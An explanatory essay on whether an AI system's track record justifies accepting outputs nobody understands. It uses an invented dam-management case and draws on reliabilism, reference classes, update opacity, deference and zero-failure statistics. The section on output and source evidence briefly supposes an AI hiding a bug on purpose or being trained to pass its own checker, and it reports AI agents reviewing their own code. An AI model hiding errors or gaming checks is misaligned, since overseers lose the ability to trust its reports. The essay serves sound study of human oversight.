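# Reliability without understanding as grounds for accepting AI outputs

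## The question and the distinctions it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce answers that their users cannot follow, such as mathematical proofs, changes to computer programs or forecasts. Users often still have evidence for such an answer, because the system has answered many similar questions before and most of its answers turned out right. Anyone who has to approve an AI's work regularly faces the question of whether this record is enough to accept the next answer or whether somebody must also understand it. The question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, and philosophers were already debating it about computer simulations well before present AI systems existed.

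In an invented case, a river authority runs ten dams on one river and its tributaries. Each morning an AI system uses the weather forecast, reservoir levels and river gauge readings to set how much water each dam will release that day. Over 1,000 days it has made 10,000 of these decisions without harm. No town has flooded and no reservoir has run dry. The authority's hydrologists can see every figure the system produces, but they cannot follow its reasons. Should they accept this morning's figures?

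### Reliability, records and opacity

The hydrologists are the overseers here, meaning the people who decide whether to accept an AI's output; an overseer can also be a body. They would most like to know the system's reliability, which is the share of cases of a stated kind, in stated conditions, in which it gives a correct output. A system might get the releases right on nearly every dry day but on only half of the days when a storm coincides with melting snow, so it has no single reliability until somebody specifies which days to count. The set of cases used to calculate reliability is called the reference class.

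Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls an algorithm reliable when it produces true outputs most of the time. That will do for a definition but hardly for a dam, since a system that was right on most days could still flood the valley every month. He adds that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record: it concerns what the process would usually do over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up. A track record is the set of checked past cases, with their successes and failures. The 10,000 decisions are therefore evidence about the system's reliability, and not the thing itself. (Nor is a record of no harm quite a record of correct decisions. A release may be badly wrong and do no damage because the storm happened to turn north.)

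A record also covers only a limited period. If the 1,000 days included no winter as wet as the coming one, or if developers have since built a suburb on the flood plain, the hydrologists face a distribution shift, meaning that the cases now before them differ from those in the record.

The system is opaque to the hydrologists, meaning that they cannot follow or check its steps. Philosophers usually start from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which Durán and Formanek (2018) quote and analyse in *Grounds for trust*. It says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly, the steps that bear on whether the result is right. Durán and Formanek point out that a person can fail to know a step either because they have no access to it or because they have access but cannot check it, since checking would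 take more time and mental capacity than a human has. For example, the river authority could print out every multiplication that its system performed this morning, but nobody could work through them all.

Opacity also comes in degrees. Boge and Paul Grünke distinguish between a process whose relevant elements a person does not know, one whose elements that person cannot know, and one whose elements nobody can know. The difference matters in practice to the hydrologists, because if an engineer at the firm that built the system could follow its steps, they could ask her about them.

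They lack understanding, which means grasping why an output is right and what would make it wrong, well enough to answer "what if" questions. A hydrologist who understood this morning's releases could say what the figures ought to be if the rain came six hours early. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, asks for something close to this when people delegate work to AI agents. He proposes that every consequential choice come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that a third party can test.

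### Evidence from the answer and evidence from its source

A simple scheme from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* helps classify the evidence available to the hydrologists. Some process P produces an output O, and somebody wants to know whether O has a property X. In his example, O is a string theory textbook and X is being broadly accurate and up to date. An output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to understand its claims. A process-focused evaluation means considering the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review behind it.

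In the dam case, P is the AI system, O is this morning's set of releases, and X is the property of keeping the river within its banks without emptying the reservoirs. Output evidence comes from examining the release figures. The hydrologists can check that no release exceeds what the gates can pass, run the figures through an ordinary flood model, or compare them with what they would have chosen themselves. Process evidence is about the system: its 10,000 decisions, the data its makers trained it on, their tests of it against historical floods, and whatever researchers can learn about its internal workings.

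The two kinds of evidence overlap. A track record counts as process evidence, but it is built from output evidence, because someone had to check the river after each release and see that nothing had gone wrong. Carlsmith therefore treats process-focused evaluation as a problem of predicting how a system's behaviour will generalise from cases where people can judge its outputs well to cases where they cannot.

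He also observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may catch an employee's innocent mistakes but miss a bug hidden on purpose, so the manager can rely on the review only with some reason to think that the employee is not hiding any. Similarly, releases that pass the authority's flood model deserve some confidence if the system reached its figures independently of the model, and less if its makers trained it to pass that model.

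### The answer, the system and the question

The demand that somebody must understand "it" could mean three things. An overseer might understand the answer, that is, why these releases are right for today's river. She might understand the system, that is, how its internal network of numbers turns forecasts into releases. Or she might understand the question, that is, what the authority asked the system to do and whether that was what the authority wanted.

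A person can have one of these without the others. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points, among *n* points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park 2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day that verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. They understood the answer, but their work did not require them to know how the model had found it. An engineer who helped train the model could easily be in the opposite position.

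Proposals for oversight have to choose which of these objects people must understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI developers about work they accepted from AI systems, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The developers would have to show that they thoroughly understand the work's design and how the code behaves. They would be explicitly exempt from having to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the industry at large can.

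The question needs separate attention because an answer may do harm even when it is correct and the overseer can see exactly why. Suppose the authority told the system to keep the river below flood level at a certain gauge, but the gauge stands upstream of the stretch that floods. Every release could meet that instruction while the stretch downstream still floods. Park makes the same point about mathematics, where a valid proof can answer a badly specified question.

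Programmers seem to be shifting their effort in this direction. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of developers at a large software company about code review, in which colleagues read a proposed change before it enters the shared program. Of the 322 who answered the questions on how reviewing had changed, 71% said their own reviewing had moved towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

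### Believing an answer and acting on it

It can be rational for a hydrologist to believe that the releases are safe and still refuse to open the gates. Her confidence should depend on the evidence, but her decision should also take into account what would happen if she were wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how far the two can separate. Let *p* be the probability that the figures are badly wrong and *L* the loss if they are. Let *C* be the extra cost of setting them aside for the day and using the staff's own figures, which have errors of their own. On a simple reckoning of expected cost, accepting is the better choice when *p* × *L* is less than *C*. Say the staff put *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *C* at $50,000. If the worst outcome is a flooded campsite, at $1 million, the expected loss from accepting is $100, and they should accept. If the worst outcome is a dam failure above a city, at $5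 billion, the expected loss is $500,000, and they should not. Their belief about the figures is the same in both cases. (Whether a clean record of 10,000 decisions can support a *p* as small as that is another matter.)

Reversibility affects *L*. If the gates can close again within the hour, a bad release does less damage. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast within AI research. When an error spoils work on making models more capable, the training run fails and the team tries again, but if the argument that a model is safe has a flaw, the team may not get a second try.

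Doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understood. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, cite general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and lithium, which they still use without one. They call a finding "verified" when someone has checked it by methods that the scientific community accepts, and "understood" when members of that community can also explain, defend and contest it. In their view, people may act on a verified finding before anyone understands it, but efforts to understand findings should start with those whose failure would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse, those on which many other findings depend, and those that bear on what people want from science.

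This is already more permissive than it may sound, because they use "verification" to mean a check on the particular finding. The hydrologists have no such check on this morning's releases beyond their flood model. If they open the gates without checking the figures themselves, they are practising deference, which means acting on an AI's judgement without checking the answer.

### More output than anyone can read

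In late 2026, AI output is opaque to overseers mostly because there is so much of it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Humphreys's definition of opacity covers this case too, because it concerns what a person knows at a given time. Code that no one has read is opaque to the team that adopts it, even if any member could follow a page of it in an afternoon. This kind of opacity has a different remedy, which is to have more readers or less code.

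According to Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's programs as of May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but they do indicate how much code people have to review. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

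Human reviewers seem to be checking code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects and counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Comments are only a proxy for attention, and cleaner code would also draw fewer of them.

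*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

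Mathematics has a similar backlog. Heidari and Mohseni describe a large set of new results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. Such a check can establish that a proof is correct even if no human understands it.

### Where people stand

On one view, reliability is enough. Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. This is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of opaque oracles* that scientists may rely on an opaque system once trustworthy researchers have established its reliability by empirical tests. The argument draws on the case of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On this view, the hydrologists may accept the releases, provided that somebody has established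 the system's reliability for days like this one.

The opposing position is that somebody must understand. Bodkin and colleagues consider it meaningless to approve AI-written output without understanding it, and Lumbroso observes that a person who understands nothing can satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no. Park holds that "the model said so" cannot end the discussion when the consequences are serious. Heidari and Mohseni, replying to Ortmann, grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge but argue that science aims at understanding for its own sake. The strict form of this position implies that the hydrologists should hold the gates until one of them can explain why the figures are right.

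On an intermediate view, whether reliability is enough depends on the case. It is enough when errors do little harm and can be reversed, and the new case resembles those in the record. The less these conditions hold, the more understanding is needed. Heidari and Mohseni hold a view close to this when they discuss the use of scientific results rather than the aims of science. On this view, the hydrologists would accept a routine release in an ordinary week, but would want reasons before emptying half a reservoir ahead of a storm unlike any in the 1,000 days.

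## The argument that a reliable process is enough

### Goldman's theory

The view that reliability is enough goes back to the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) dropped an assumption common among earlier philosophers, that a person with a justified belief can say what justifies it, and looked at what causes the belief. He observed that the ways of forming beliefs that people consider bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while those they consider good, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly lead to truth. He concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, a theory known as process reliabilism. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification.

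Justification comes in degrees on this theory. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far off, because people make more mistakes when they glimpse things from a distance. Goldman does not say exactly how reliable a process must be, but he does not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false.

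Even good reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion, so the standard of reliability needs refining for reasoning. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The river authority's system can be at most conditionally reliable, because it works from a weather forecast. If the forecast puts the storm in the wrong valley, the releases can be wrong even when the calculations are right.

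The important consequence for AI is that a person can be justified in a belief without being able to show it. Goldman's example is someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has since forgotten the evidence. Her memory preserves the belief and its justification, though she could not defend the belief if asked.

With some hesitation, Goldman counted only events in the believer's own nervous system as part of the process that produces a belief. If a hydrologist believes the releases are right because they appear on her screen, the process in his sense is her habit of believing what it shows. He did not have machines in mind, and applying his theory to AI means extending the process to include the machine.

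### The argument applied to AI

The argument for accepting opaque answers can then be set out in five steps.

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works.
2. People already form justified beliefs in this way, through memory, instruments and experts that they cannot check.
3. Some AI systems are as reliable as those sources on questions of a certain kind.
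4. The opacity of these systems is no greater obstacle to justification than the opacity of those sources.
5. So people can be justified in believing such a system's answers to questions of that kind without understanding them.

Examples for premise 2 are easy to find. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that doctors use MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow the case of an expert bird-watcher who recognises a flycatcher at once but cannot describe the mental steps. A novice who guesses the same species is also right, but only the expert is justified. Smart and colleagues think that people who use machine learning are already reliabilists in practice, because they have no other ground for believing an opaque model's output.

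Premise 4 is easier to doubt. A scanner's makers understand its physics even though the doctor doesn't, and a human expert can at least answer questions. Memory is a closer parallel, since people relied on it long before anyone studied how it works. But they had a lifetime's experience of where it fails, which nobody has with a new AI system. Premise 3 needs evidence, and most recent work on reliabilism and AI is about that evidence.

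### Computational reliabilism

The best-developed version of the argument is Durán's computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma illustrate it with an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. To find out whether dose-AI is reliable, medical staff look for what the theory calls reliability indicators, which they can examine without following the system's steps. Durán and Jongsma take over four from Durán and Formanek's work on simulations:

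- Verification and validation. Verification compares the system's solutions with known solutions, and validation compares its results with experimental data. Agreement is a reason to expect correct results in similar cases.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers examine whether a result reflects the core of a model or some poor simplification in it. A result that persists when they vary the simplifications is less likely to be an accident of the model.
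- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers tend to keep methods that work and abandon those that fail, so a system built with long-used methods inherits some of their credit.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists assess the design and the results, and they may notice faults that a test misses.

In his later chapter, Durán sorts a longer list of indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and data handling. The second is scientific practice, meaning how far the system draws on expertise and established theory. The third is social and covers how other researchers debate, test and try to replicate the system's results.

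Durán uses a face classifier to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection with research on either.

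A reliabilist would find this verdict hard to defend, because if the network gave true answers about 95% of the time wherever anyone used it, it would be reliable by Goldman's standard, whatever it left out. Durán's verdict makes more sense as a prediction. A classifier with no basis in what is known about crime has probably picked up something peculiar to those photographs, and its success will not carry over to others. Durán himself wonders whether the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set. On this reading, his second and third types are evidence about how well the system will do on cases outside its tests.

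The social indicators can also set limits on use. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers using a system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients whose immune systems were already impaired. The researchers largely accepted this concern, and later laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. The debate helped establish which patients the system's suggestion was suitable for.

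Durán does not rank or weight the indicators. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, regard this as flexibility, since different indicators can support different degrees of trust and researchers can add new ones. But it gives an overseer little procedure to follow. Two river authorities could examine the same indicators, reach opposite decisions and have no way to settle which was right.

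### Whether transparency solves the problem

Durán and Jongsma argue that looking inside a system, which many people prefer to collecting indicators from outside it, only moves the problem to a second algorithm. To make an opaque system A transparent, engineers build an algorithm P that reports which variables and relations in A led to the output. If A classifies skin cancers, P might report that the output depended on the size, shape and colour of a mole. But a doctor needs some reason to believe that P describes A correctly, since P could have left out a variable that mattered. If P is opaque too, she would need a third algorithm to explain P, and then a fourth. She can stop when she has evidence that P is reliable, but then she might as well have asked for evidence that A is reliable.

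The regress is less serious if P is simple enough to read in full. The doctor then only has to know whether P matches A, and engineers can test that by varying the colour of the mole in the image and seeing whether A's output changes as P predicts. Such a test is still evidence of reliability, so Durán and Jongsma are right that transparency cannot replace such evidence. But the same article adds transparency to the list of indicators and even calls it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

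### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known counterexample to process reliabilism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), comes from Laurence BonJour. In 1980 he imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day the power causes Norman to believe that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks that Norman is not justified in believing this, yet process reliabilism seems to imply that he is.

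Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp is closer to the case of AI. Without telling Truetemp, a surgeon has put a device in his head. It measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp believes it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he has no idea why he thinks so. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature.

Suppose the hydrologists found an unlabelled box on their network that printed a set of releases, and the releases were always right. The hydrologists would be in much the same position as Truetemp. Most people would call them reckless if they opened the gates based only on what the box printed, however reliable it was.

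Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by the list on which its source belongs. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the unreliable list, so people call Norman's belief unjustified. This may well explain the reaction, but it makes the judgement depend on what people have observed about a process, which is only evidence of its reliability. Jack Lyons instead restricts the theory so that a belief that does not rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a mixture of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. That excludes Norman's belief, but it does not help the hydrologists. They infer that the releases are right from the fact that the box printed them, so they need some justification for thinking the box can be trusted.

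Goldman's original paper also has a proviso about contrary evidence. Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has good reason to trust, tell him falsely that these memories are the product of amnesia. If he goes on believing the memories, he is not justified, because using his evidence properly would have led him to stop. Similarly, an overseer who ignores a credible report of a fault would not be justified in accepting the output, even if the report later turned out to be wrong. The proviso does not clearly cover Norman, who has no evidence against his power.

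Whatever one thinks of Norman, an overseer cannot observe a system's reliability directly, so she can only follow the rule "accept the output if there is good evidence that the system is reliable". Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism must work this way if it is to guide action. They note that Durán and Formanek already expect people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable.

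A reliabilist can accept all this and still deny that anyone must understand the answer. Goldman remarks in a note that if people learned from experience that their wishes came true, the beliefs they based on that experience would be justified. Likewise, Norman could justify trusting his hunches by writing down a hundred of them and checking them, without a theory of clairvoyance. Reliabilists also point out that the demand for evidence has to stop somewhere. If every source needed backing from another, nobody could form a first justified belief, and animals and young children, who have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, would have no justified beliefs. This argument supports trusting eyesight, but it gives little support for trusting the unlabelled box, which the hydrologists could have checked against other sources.

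The checks must also be independent of the system. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she notes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct, although her only evidence about the tank is the gauge. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but her method could not have revealed an error. The hydrologists would repeat her mistake if they judged past releases by the system's own estimates of the river level.

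### The generality problem

Evidence of reliability has to be evidence about some process, and it is not obvious which. Conee and Feldman (1998) pressed this difficulty, known as the generality problem, with the case of Smith, who sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is one near his house. A particular chain of events, from the light to his eyes to his brain, caused the belief. Only a type of process has a success rate, and this chain belongs to many types, including perception, vision, and recognising a maple on a sunny afternoon. Goldman had already noticed that a process described narrowly enough happens only once and is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

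The dam case involves choosing a reference class. Suppose the hydrologists review the 10,000 past decisions with hindsight and mark 200 as wrong, although none did any harm. There is a flood warning this morning, and the supplier last updated the model 30 days ago.

| Reference class | Decisions | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
| Days with a flood warning | 200 | 150 | 75% |
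| Days since the last model update | 300 | 297 | 99% |
| Days with a flood warning since the last update | 0 | 0 | none |

This morning belongs to all four classes, so a manager who wants to open the gates can correctly cite 99%, while a colleague who doesn't can correctly cite 75%. The class that most resembles this morning contains no cases. Narrower classes are usually more relevant, but they contain fewer cases, sometimes too few to prove much.

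Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose the right type. Erik Olsson appeals to how ordinary people describe the process. In an experiment by Martin Jönsson, people who watched film clips of characters reaching conclusions tended to agree on the verb for how the characters had reached them. For the dam, ordinary usage would probably give something like "the computer worked it out", which is far too broad. James Beebe's answer is more useful here. He would take the broadest class that no statistically relevant feature divides further. Flood warnings divide the record, because the success rate is 75% on days with a warning and about 98.5% on other days, so on his account the hydrologists can't treat both kinds of day as one class.

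Critics reply that this procedure can become trivial, because some combination of dates, temperatures and gauge readings will separate exactly the 200 wrong decisions from the others, leaving every class with a success rate of either 0% or 100%. An overseer can avoid this by using only features that she can observe in advance and has some reason to connect with the system's errors. Hydrologists, for example, separate flood days from other days because they know that a river behaves differently when the ground is saturated. Somebody who knew nothing about rivers might have divided the record by days of the week. The overseer therefore still has to understand something about the subject, even if the argument from reliability excuses her from understanding the answer.

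As Michael Bishop argues, the problem arises for anyone who justifies a belief by saying that its source is reliable, even if they reject reliabilism. A hydrologist who defends the releases by citing the system's record therefore faces it too.

Durán accepts that some algorithms may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment and had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the best diagnosis of local doctors. (The local doctors may sometimes have been the ones in error, but the American record could not settle that.)

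### When an update changes the process

The 98% figure is also flawed because it combines decisions by two versions of the model. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens when a new version gives a different output for the same input and expert users cannot say why. Users learn over time when to trust a system and when to be careful, but they learn this about the version they are using. If the supplier changes the model without telling them, they go on trusting it for reasons that may no longer apply. The same can happen without retraining, if the supplier changes how the system processes its data or the threshold at which it issues a warning.

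Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about updates, so that users hear of a change when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. They do not recommend announcing every update, since users would stop reading the announcements, or halting updates, since a model that never changes gradually stops fitting its surroundings. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but Ferrario and Hatherley consider this too coarse, because many smaller changes are permissible and still alter how people should use the outputs.

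The hydrologists could recover part of the old record by running the new version on the stored data from the 970 days before the update. The earlier checks still count in the new version's favour wherever it chooses the same releases as the old one, but somebody has to check any releases that differ. If most of the differences fell on days with flood warnings, the hydrologists would learn this from the comparison, but not from the 99% success rate since the update.

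Even this would miss changes outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related puzzle from Matthew Frise, who observes that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a belief based on "the forecast" has no single reliability. The dam system takes a forecast as its input. If the weather service replaces its model, the process that produces the releases changes, even though nobody has touched the system at the dam.

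### The user, the stakes and the certifier

Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but amend it in three ways. First, they argue that a person's belief is produced by the machine and the person reading its output together, so reliability has to be assessed for both. They describe a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this to mean that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. This amendment brings the theory back towards Goldman, who located the process in the believer.

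Their second amendment is that the required success rate should rise with the stakes. The robot also maps radiation, and a mistake in those maps could kill someone. One could get the same practical result by keeping the standard for belief fixed and applying a stricter standard to action, as expected-loss calculations do. Either way, a success rate alone is not enough, because it counts every error equally. Humphreys has objected to reliabilism on this ground. He thinks that if a face-recognition system names an innocent person as a suspect, that may be reason to stop calling it reliable, even though its success rate has hardly changed.

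Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, answers the objection by arguing that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds into a flight because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path. The software had a good record, but a formal check for the new rocket would have exposed the fault. This reply explains a failure well after it happens but helps less beforehand, when the overseer would have to know which indicator is missing.

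In the third amendment, Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers judge the indicators, because most users cannot. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, a list of the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems its developers expect. They concede that computational reliabilism therefore cannot avoid every question of transparency. It also seems to follow that a certificate should name the system version and conditions of use it covers, or the user will face the reference-class problem again.

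### What a decision-maker owes to others

Smart and colleagues grant that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but argue that some decisions also need moral justification, which reliability does not supply. They discuss COMPAS, a program used in the United States to score how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner who stays in jail partly because of her score cannot explain extenuating circumstances to the program. In their view, people must be able to contest such a decision, and somebody must be accountable for it. They recommend surrounding the model with human procedures that secure both, which they call a moral "wrapper".

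The point about extenuating circumstances applies better to a scoring program with fixed inputs than to the general-purpose models of 2026, which can take in new information and revise an answer. But a model that revises its answer is still not accountable for it. If the dam system floods a farmer's fields to spare a town, she may accept that the system is right 98% of the time and still want someone at the authority to hear her objection and answer for the decision.

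Durán and Jongsma accept that in medicine a justified belief in an output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Doctors who agree entirely about an algorithm's reliability can still respond differently to its output. If it correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

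### When deference is rational

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) begins with an argument that an overseer who has good evidence that a system is reliable should give no weight to her own opinion. If the system is right in 98% of cases and a hydrologist in 90%, she does best by copying it. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she ends up with her own answers and is right 90% of the time.

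Lange rejects this conclusion. A system with an excellent record may still have missed something the user knows, and its success encourages people to assume that it has not. Because an opaque system does not supply reasons, users who set aside their own are also left with none. He proposes that people defer by default to a system of proven superiority, but withhold or reconsider their deference when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange presents this as a way of weighing all the evidence, though in practice it looks more like deference with exceptions. He thought few systems in use in 2025 would easily qualify for this deference.

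Under his rule, the hydrologists could accept the releases on an ordinary day but not this morning, at least not without further checks, because nobody has tested the updated model under a flood warning. The earlier comparison may not hold on days with a flood warning, when the system is right only 75% of the time and an experienced hydrologist might do better.

The last of Lange's exceptions is the hardest to apply to an opaque system. If a hydrologist hears that a gate jammed overnight and knows that the system receives no data about gates, she has a clear reason to overrule it. But if she knows only that the ground upstream is unusually wet, she may not know whether the system has already allowed for it, and she could correct for the same water twice by adjusting the releases herself.

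## How much a record without failures proves

Suppose the hydrologists could settle every worry about reference classes and updates. The model does not change, the coming years resemble the last 1,000 days, and each decision has the same small chance of failing, independently of the others. Suppose also that "failure" means a decision that does harm, so that the record contains 10,000 decisions and no failures. Even with these assumptions in the system's favour, the record proves less than most people would expect.

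### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that any one decision fails. The chance that *n* decisions in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* decisions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three.

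In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who sometimes read reports of zero complication rates. If a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a particular disaster, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

For the dam system, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The authority will make another 50,000 decisions over the next fourteen years or so, and at that rate about 15 of them would fail. Nobody should expect 15 failures, but a system with that failure rate would still have had about one chance in twenty of producing the hydrologists' record.

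Stricter reliability standards require longer runs without failures. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The utility company offered to show the regulator that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. For 99% confidence, the run must be long enough that software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of completing it without failing. That means 0.999^*n* = 0.01, so *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999, or 4,603 demands after rounding up.

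One failure makes the test much harder to pass. Littlewood and Wright calculate that if the software had failed on the 1,000th demand, it would have needed 5,635 further demands without a failure after the repair. They reject the simpler policy of repairing the fault and repeating the original test, because a system given the same test often enough will eventually pass by luck.

### From a bound to a prediction

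Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating the bound as the failure rate. After 4,603 demands without a failure, there is still a 1% chance that the rate is higher than 1 in 1,000, and it could be much higher. An operator instead wants to know the chance of getting through the next year without a failure.

Bayesian statistics can supply that figure. The observer starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and revises it in the light of the record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for software that runs continuously. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Littlewood and Strigini begin from a kind of ignorance in which every value of λ is equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the belief about λ has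 the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over that density gives the reliability *R*:

*R*(*t*) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run without failure, whether for a day or a century, therefore has only even odds of running that long again without failure. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the system's reliability would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before the odds were even that it would run for another billion.

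The formula works much the same for decisions as for hours. After 10,000 clean decisions, there is an even chance that the authority's next 10,000 will all be clean, and a chance of 10,000 / 60,000, or one in six, that the next 50,000 will be.

After *n* successes in *n* attempts, a similar calculation gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini apply it to methods of building software. If a supplier's method has produced eight safe control systems out of eight, the chance that the ninth will be safe is 9/10. Few methods have a record long enough to give a much higher chance.

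The dam system's next decision looks far safer, with a 1 in 10,002 chance of failure. That is almost exactly the 1 in 10,000 that the staff assumed when they weighed the expected cost of opening the gates, so the record supports their figure as a best guess. If the dam were above a city, the same calculation would tell them to accept the releases only if *p* was below 1 in 100,000, and the record is too short to support that figure. Bringing the 95% bound down that far would take 300,000 decisions without a failure, made every morning for 82 years.

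The assumption that decisions fail independently is also doubtful here, because the ten decisions made each morning use the same forecast. It would be safer to count 1,000 days without a failure rather than individual decisions. The chance of fourteen years without a failure is still about one in six, but if decisions fail together, a single bad day could flood several towns. And if only days with a flood warning are dangerous, the record contains 20 relevant days, and the bound on the failure rate for such a day is 14%.

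### Prior belief

Under the prior behind (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a system is as likely to fail nine times in ten as once in ten. Nobody would believe that of a system whose makers had tested it on historical floods.

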